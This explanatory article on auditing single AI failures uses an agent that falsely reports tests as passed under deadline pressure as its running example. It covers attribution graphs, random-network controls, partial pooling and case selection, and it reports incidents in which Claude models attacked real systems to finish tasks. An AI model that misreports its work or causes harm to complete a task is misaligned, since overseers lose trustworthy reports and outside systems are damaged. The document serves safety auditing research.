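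Only one of the two researchers provided enough data. The first analysis found that a short night raised blood glucose by about 1% (*p* = 0.023). After the researchers adjusted the statistical model, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.66). An auditor with a few dozen runs could also reach a conclusion that depends on the choice of analysis, and should make that choice before seeing the results.

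Some interventions have effects that do not wear off. A pupil who has learned a skill cannot easily unlearn it, so education researchers often use single-case designs that compare a baseline phase with an intervention phase, with many measurements in each. An auditor can usually avoid this problem by starting every run from the same saved copy of the agent. Separate phases are still useful when the agent works with people or live websites that the auditor cannot reset.

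### Tracing the computation on one input

Editing the prompt shows that the deadline matters, but not how it leads to the false report. To find out how, an auditor can use an attribution graph, which describes the steps a model used to produce one token on one prompt.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks using features, few of which are active at once and many of which match recognisable concepts. For the prompt under study, they add whatever error the transcoder leaves and freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one. The result gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. An arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* then has the strength

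*A*<sub>s→t</sub> = *a*<sub>s</sub> × *w*<sub>s→t</sub>

where *a*<sub>s</sub> is the activity of *s* and *w*<sub>s→t</sub> is the weight of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If one feature has activity 2 and weight 0.5 and another has activity 1 and weight −0.3, the total is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.

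In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and each path runs through features that promote that word's first letter.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not show why the model attended to particular tokens. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model which of three years World War II ended in, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In other cases, error terms hide the computation. For an obfuscated request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the request were error nodes, so the graph could not trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also leave out inactive features, so they may miss the cause when a model invents an answer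 because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, and Franco and colleagues' ACC++ traces attention without a transcoder. Attention is probably central to the false report, because the agent has to use information from a crash message that may be thousands of tokens earlier. The auditor also has to choose a token to explain. A graph for the word "passed" holds fixed everything the agent wrote before it, so if the agent's earlier reasoning had already led to a false report, the graph will start too late to explain why. Resampling the reasoning can help the auditor find the right token.

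Choices in the analysis can also determine which explanation an auditor finds. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traced a model's error on a mathematics problem mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the reasoning in the prompt contributed little. The paper concludes that the model had a built-in preference for the wrong token. Some other methods exclude that marker by design, so they could not have produced this explanation.

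### Describing graphs automatically

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that an attribution graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features and takes an experienced researcher about two hours to read. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the reading and extends it to many inputs.

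ADAG traces each input separately, using individual neurons as its features. For each neuron it records which input tokens caused its activity and which output tokens it made more likely. It then groups neurons whose records are similar on the inputs where they occur together. One language model writes a description of each group, and another predicts the group's records from the description alone. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

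On a question about state capitals, ADAG's automatic descriptions of what activated each group scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's. Its descriptions of each group's effects on the output scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison is biased towards ADAG, because it generated 20 descriptions of each group and kept the one that scored best.

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to advise taking five leftover pills at once. They grouped neurons using about 150 variants of the prompt, then switched each group off or doubled its activity on the original prompt. Without these changes, 28% of answers were harmful.

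| ADAG's label for the group | Correlation with harmful answers across variants | Harmful answers, group switched off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

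The first two groups behave as expected from their correlations. The neurons in the second group respond to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint about earlier advice. But although "medication safety deflection" contributes more on variants with fewer harmful answers, switching it off on the original prompt eliminates harmful answers. "Urgent medication reminders" shows the same reversal. An auditor relying on the label and the correlation across variants would have expected the opposite effect on this prompt.

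The reversals may have an ordinary explanation. The correlation uses a group's contribution to the output, not its activity, and Arora and colleagues think the "reminders" group handles instruction-following in general. This possible broader role is also a reason to check what else an intervention changes. When they switched off the "pills safety redirect" group, 21% of answers were incoherent, up from 5%.

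For the false report, the auditor would suppress the features that seem to carry the deadline's influence, rerun the case 30 times and check that the agent still does its other work. As a control, the auditor would suppress the same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers. Birardi and Paulo used such a control when they swapped features to make a model name the capital of a different state. Swapping labelled features worked for 72.8% of state pairs, while swapping random features worked for 0.7%. On questions about painters, swapping labelled features worked only 18.9% of the time, so labels that work in one domain may be much less useful in another.

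### Explanations of nothing

An investigator who looks hard enough at one case can nearly always find a story that fits it. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions that appeared to predict the people's emotions. They got this result because they ran many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

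*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a language model whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. Some of its activations still correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations. It is harder to deal with results that are well above chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network. A random network's activations still depend on the words in the text, so a probe can detect a word like "terrible" from them even though the network does not compute sentiment.

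The paper distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail. Applied to the false report, they suggest these controls:

| Failure | In the false-report case | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | One edit out of twelve seems to work by luck | Fresh runs and a correction for the number of edits |
| Poor fit | The deadline explains most false reports, but five of 30 remain without it | Report what the explanation leaves over |
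| Several explanations fit equally well | Features for urgency and features for pleasing the user could each be enough | Suppress them separately and together |
| The measurement does not match the claim | A probe detects urgency, but the model may not use it | Compare with a randomised network, then intervene |

The third failure is the most serious, according to the paper, because more data of the same kind does not fix it. As with redundant edges in a circuit, suppressing one group of features at a time could leave the rate at 60%, and the auditor might dismiss both groups. If the auditor cannot tell from the experiments which explanation is correct, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations.

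These controls can take little compute. Shuffling labels or randomly rotating the activations at one layer requires at most one forward pass. With 20 randomised versions, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, just below 0.05.

A network with random weights cannot write a false report, so an auditor can use it to test the probe and the graph but not the behavioural experiments. To test those, the auditor could randomly mark 18 of the 30 original runs as "false", give them to the same investigator and see whether it finds an equally convincing cause.

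In a stricter test, the auditor writes down what the explanation implies for new variants before running any of them. If deadlines cause the false reports, moving the meeting to next week should reduce them, and a demanding customer without a deadline should make little difference. If any kind of pressure is enough, the demanding customer should increase them. Someone who does not know the favoured explanation should write the variants.

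The auditor can then compare these predictions with those of someone who has only read the transcript. Anthropic ran a similar comparison in the CHIVE experiments, and no predictor with interpretability tools did better than one that saw only the transcript. The tools can still suggest interventions that someone reading only the transcript could not. But an attribution graph should make an auditor more confident in an explanation only if the graph improves the predictions.

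### Borrowing strength from other cases

After auditing several false reports, the auditor can use the other cases to improve the estimate for each one. Partial pooling does this with a weighted average:

pooled estimate for case *i* = λ<sub>i</sub> × (case *i*'s own estimate) + (1 − λ<sub>i</sub>) × (average over cases)

λ<sub>i</sub> = τ² / (τ² + *s*<sub>i</sub>²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across cases, and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the standard error of the case's own estimate. If the true effect is the same in every case, τ is zero and every case gets the average. If a case has so many runs that *s*<sub>i</sub> is close to zero, it keeps its own estimate.

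Suppose that removing the deadline lowers the rate of false reports by 20 percentage points on average across cases, with a τ of 15 points. For one case, the result depends on the number of runs:

| Runs with and without the deadline | Own estimate | Standard error | λ | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | −40 | 28 | 0.22 | −24 |
| 30 and 30 | −43 | 11 | 0.64 | −35 |
| 300 and 300 | −43 | 4 | 0.95 | −42 |

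With five runs of each version, a case's own runs provide little information about it, so its pooled estimate stays near the average across cases. The other cases hardly affect the estimate once there are 300 runs of each version.

The formula works well if the true effects cluster around their average. If removing the deadline lowers the rate by 40 points in half of the cases and does nothing in the rest, partial pooling pulls every estimate towards −20, which is not the true effect in any case. The auditor should then divide the cases into two groups and pool within each, but only if something other than the estimated effect distinguishes the groups. Sorting cases by their noisy estimates would create two groups even if the true effect were the same in every case.

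### Testing whether pooling loses information

*Toward a Psychology of Individuals* (Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen, 2025) proposed the ergodicity information index to measure how much information is lost when one population-level structure represents everybody. The method starts with a network for each person and one for the whole population. A line (an edge) between two variables in a network means that they are related.

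The index measures how much more complicated the individual networks are than the population's. Each person gets a prime number, and each edge gets the product of the numbers of everyone who has it. With three people numbered 2, 3 and 5, an edge they all share has the value 30, and an edge that only the third person has is 5. Since every product has only one set of prime factors, the value records exactly who has the edge. A standard compression program then shrinks the list of edges, and the compressed length serves as the measure of complexity. Golino and Christensen's code for the *Ergodicity Information Index* calculates

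index = (√(*D* + 1))<sup>(*K*<sub>ind</sub> / *K*<sub>pop</sub>) / ln *E*</sup>

where *K*<sub>ind</sub> and *K*<sub>pop</sub> are the average compressed lengths for the individuals and the population, *D* is the number of clusters of variables in the population network, and *E* is the number of different edges found in the individual networks. With *D* = 3 and *E* = 20, the index is about 1.4 if the individual list is one and a half times as long as the population's, and 2.0 if it is three times as long.

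An index of 1.4 means little alone, so a test compares it with indices from scrambled data. According to EGAnet's *Bootstrap Test for the Ergodicity Information Index*, the program swaps the edges each person shares with the population for random population edges and keeps the person's unique edges. If the real index is significantly lower than the scrambled ones, the program reports that the population network is sufficient to describe everyone. Otherwise, it reports that the network is insufficient.

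In an earlier version of the instructions, on RDocumentation, a result that does not differ significantly from the scrambled data counts as evidence that the population network is sufficient. The two versions would therefore lead to opposite advice from the same result, which an auditor should treat as inconclusive.

The default setting also records only whether an edge exists. If control and effort are positively related in one child and negatively related in another, both children have the same edge, so the index can miss the kind of difference that most worries critics of group research. A weighted setting is available.

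For language models, the index would suit long conversations in which several probes give scores at every turn. It would not work on the activations from one fixed input, because they do not vary between runs. Auditors who only want to know whether they can pool failure rates can use a simpler check: set aside some runs of each case and test whether the average rate over cases predicts them as well as the case's own rate does. This also shows how much accuracy is lost by pooling. A verdict of "not ergodic" is less informative, since Hamaker and Schuurman conclude from existing tests that individuals nearly always differ to some extent.

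### Dense data on few brains

Some neuroscientists have already moved in this direction. A conventional study of learning scans 20 to 30 or more people before and after training, aligns the scans to a common template and averages the results. Leipold and Moffat (2025), in *Individual-specific precision neuroimaging of learning-related plasticity*, explain that an area with the same function can lie in different places in different people, so averaging blurs it. People may also use different strategies for the same task, so the average map may not describe any of them.

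Precision neuroimaging tests fewer people and often collects five to ten times as many trials per condition from each. Researchers analyse each brain in its own anatomy and find the relevant areas with a short task, such as tapping a finger to locate the region that controls the hand. They generalise by repeating the study with more people. Leipold and Moffat stress that this approach reallocates resources rather than saving them, and they do not consider it better for every question. *Group-to-Individual Generalizability and Individual-Level Inferences in Cognitive Neuroscience* likewise proposes combining the two kinds of study.

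Only some of these reasons apply to language models. Auditors need no template to find the same neuron on two inputs, and they learn almost nothing from repeating a forward pass, whereas repeating a noisy brain scan makes the measurements more reliable. To get dense data about one input, auditors have to sample more answers, edit the text and intervene on activations. The variety of strategies is the reason that applies best, because inputs for the same task can also fall into groups with different circuits.

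### Choosing cases

Case studies cannot cover the practically unlimited inputs a model can receive, but they do not need to if the causes of failure recur. Suppose that a safety test produces 100 false reports and the auditor investigates 20 chosen at random. A cause behind 10 of the 100 has a 9.5% chance of not appearing in the sample, while a cause behind only one will probably be missed. Case studies can therefore find common causes but cannot rule out rare ones, which an attacker may be looking for.

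Choosing cases at random matters because striking cases are unlikely to be typical. CHIVE looks for unexpected behaviour, which is sensible for finding new problems but would distort estimates of how common each problem is. The same applies to incidents that reach the news.

Case studies also cannot produce a failure rate, because every case was chosen for being a failure. But combined with a population test, they can be used to split the rate by cause. If 1% of test prompts lead to a false report, and 12 of 20 randomly chosen cases depend on a deadline, then deadlines account for false reports on about 0.6% of prompts. With only 20 cases, the plausible range is roughly 0.4% to 0.8%.

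Anthropic investigated several incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems, and analysed the cases before generalising. It found that two problems recurred across the incidents to varying degrees: the model tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to cause harm to finish a task. These findings don't show how often such incidents happen.

### What to use for which question

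| Audit question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| How many failures should a developer expect per million requests? | A random sample of traffic |
| Is the new model safer overall than the old one? | The same large set of inputs for both |
| Why did the agent write this false report? | Reruns, edits and interventions on this case |
| Would a proposed fix have made this failure less likely? | Reruns of this case with the fix |
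| Where should a monitor's threshold be for security questions? | Labelled conversations from that group |
| Does a circuit found on some prompts explain others? | Transfer tests between groups of similar prompts |
| What causes most failures? | A population test, then a random sample of failed cases |

Groups are most useful when a decision has to apply to future inputs that resemble known ones. The auditor has to show that the members of a group respond alike, for instance by rerunning a few separately.

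The full procedure for one case could take 600 runs: 30 of the original, 360 for twelve edits, 60 for an intervention and its control, and 150 for five new variants. A population test with 10,000 prompts would use about as much compute as 16 case studies if all the runs were equally long. Auditors can save compute in case studies by starting each run just before the failure, unless an edit concerns something much earlier.

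Tracing also takes time and compute. Reading one graph by hand for each of the 16 cases would take about 32 hours if each case were as simple as a short factual prompt, and agent transcripts are far longer. Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute, although researchers can reuse it for every later input. ADAG avoids this training by using the model's own neurons. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, computes graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users change individual features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini can produce useful annotations, but the test covered only 15 reference graphs from a single model.

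For most cases, it makes sense to start with reruns and edits, which need no access to the model's internals, and to trace the computation only if they don't rule out rival explanations. Anthropic tried attribution graphs as one of several practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so developers can use them in a real audit. Serious incidents may justify much more effort. For its investigation of the attacks on real systems, Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, an initial eight weeks and as much further time as it needed.
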